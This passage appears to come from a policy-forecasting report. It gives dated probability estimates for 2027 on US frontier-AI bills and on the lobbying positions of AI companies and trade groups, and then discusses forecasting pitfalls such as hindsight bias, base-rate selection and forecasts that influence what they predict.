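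A clause overriding state laws is the most likely cause of a sudden change in these positions. Some Democrats also like a single national rule. Representative Scott Peters praised the July FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state laws. If negotiators put that clause back to win Republican votes, OpenAI and the associations would have a reason to support the bill, and many safety groups would turn against it.

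### Ten forecasts for 2027

The probabilities below are this report's estimates, made in early December 2026. Only actions during 2027 count, and each bill's name also refers to any successor bills.

| Deadline | Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | A House member introduces a successor to the FRONTIER Act | 85% | The bill's page on Congress.gov |
| June 30 | CCIA, NetChoice or Chamber of Progress publicly opposes at least one of the three bills | 90% | A published letter or written testimony |
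| June 30 | OpenAI asks Congress to pass a bill that requires outside audits and leaves stricter state laws in force | 25% | A company statement or testimony that names the bill |
| June 30 | Anthropic asks Congress to pass at least one of the three bills | 55% | A company statement or testimony that names the bill |
| June 30 | A Republican senator cosponsors the MONITOR Act | 30% | The list of cosponsors on Congress.gov |
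| September 30 | A committee of either chamber votes to send one of the three bills to the floor | 35% | The committee's recorded action |
| October 31 | Nvidia reports lobbying on the SAFE AI Act | 35% | Its lobbying reports for the first three quarters |
| December 31 | The US Chamber of Commerce opposes the SAFE AI Act's liability clause | 60% | A letter or testimony that mentions the clause |
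| December 31 | The House passes a bill that requires outside audits or government testing of frontier models | 40% | The House's vote record |
| December 31 | A requirement of that kind becomes federal law | 10% | The text of the enacted law |

The last forecast is higher than the 4 percent estimated for a single bill because Congress could pass the requirement in any of several bills or add it to the annual defense bill. The forecast about trade associations is slightly higher than the 86 percent base rate because the associations have three bills to oppose and all three leave stricter state laws in place.

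The number for Anthropic was the hardest to choose. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 by name, and Amodei has promised to lobby in person, but the company may prefer to promote its own revised draft. Nvidia named only three chip bills in its reports for the first half of 2026, which supports a low number, but the possible cap on computing power supports a higher one. The number for the US Chamber is no higher than 60 percent because some of its members use AI rather than build it.

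If every probability in the table is right, the ten forecasts should score about 0.19 on average. Luck could easily move that by 0.06 in either direction, and further if one event, such as a serious AI accident, settled several forecasts at once. Forecasters therefore can't judge whether the method works from a single year's score. They would need dozens of questions across several bills to tell skill from luck.

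### Errors special to forecasting

People tend to remember being more certain than they were. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The remedy is to write down each forecast with its date and reasons, and to record any update as a new entry instead of editing the old one.

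Counting only measures that reached a vote makes resistance look rarer than it is. Suppose opponents fight 40 of 100 bills and kill 30 of them in committee, while 20 of the other 60 die for other reasons. Of the 50 bills that reach a vote, opponents fought only 10, or 20 percent, compared with 40 percent of all the bills. A forecaster should build base rates from all introduced bills, including forgotten ones.

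Drafters also soften bills before opponents have to act. SB 53 lost its audits before the final vote, so its short list of opponents is weak evidence of how companies would have treated an audit mandate. The same could happen to the SAFE AI Act, since its sponsors are still asking for comments. If they drop the limits on growth before introducing the bill, Nvidia's silence would not prove the table wrong. The fairest approach is to tie each forecast to a provision and void the forecast if the provision is deleted. The forecaster should also list deleted provisions separately, because a deletion may be the clearest sign that someone objected in private.

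Shocks can change who supports a measure within weeks. Senator Tim Scott endorsed chip controls less than a month after the Nvidia scandal broke, and the announcement of the Mythos model helped persuade Trahan to sponsor a bill. A forecaster could not have named those events a year ahead, but can allow for events like them. If a shock big enough to change a company's position has a 5 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. Year-long forecasts should therefore stay further from 0 and 100 percent than one-month forecasts.

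Publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. OpenAI might endorse a bill partly to show that critics were wrong to expect opposition, or Schiff might add a review deadline after reading that companies would demand one. A low published chance of passage can also discourage a bill's supporters, which gives its opponents a reason to publish low numbers. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving some forecasts to a third party in a sealed, dated file and opening them after the deadline. But drafters can't use a sealed forecast, so forecasts with a practical purpose have to be public. If the forecaster assigns questions to the sealed and public sets at random, comparing their scores would help show how much publication matters.
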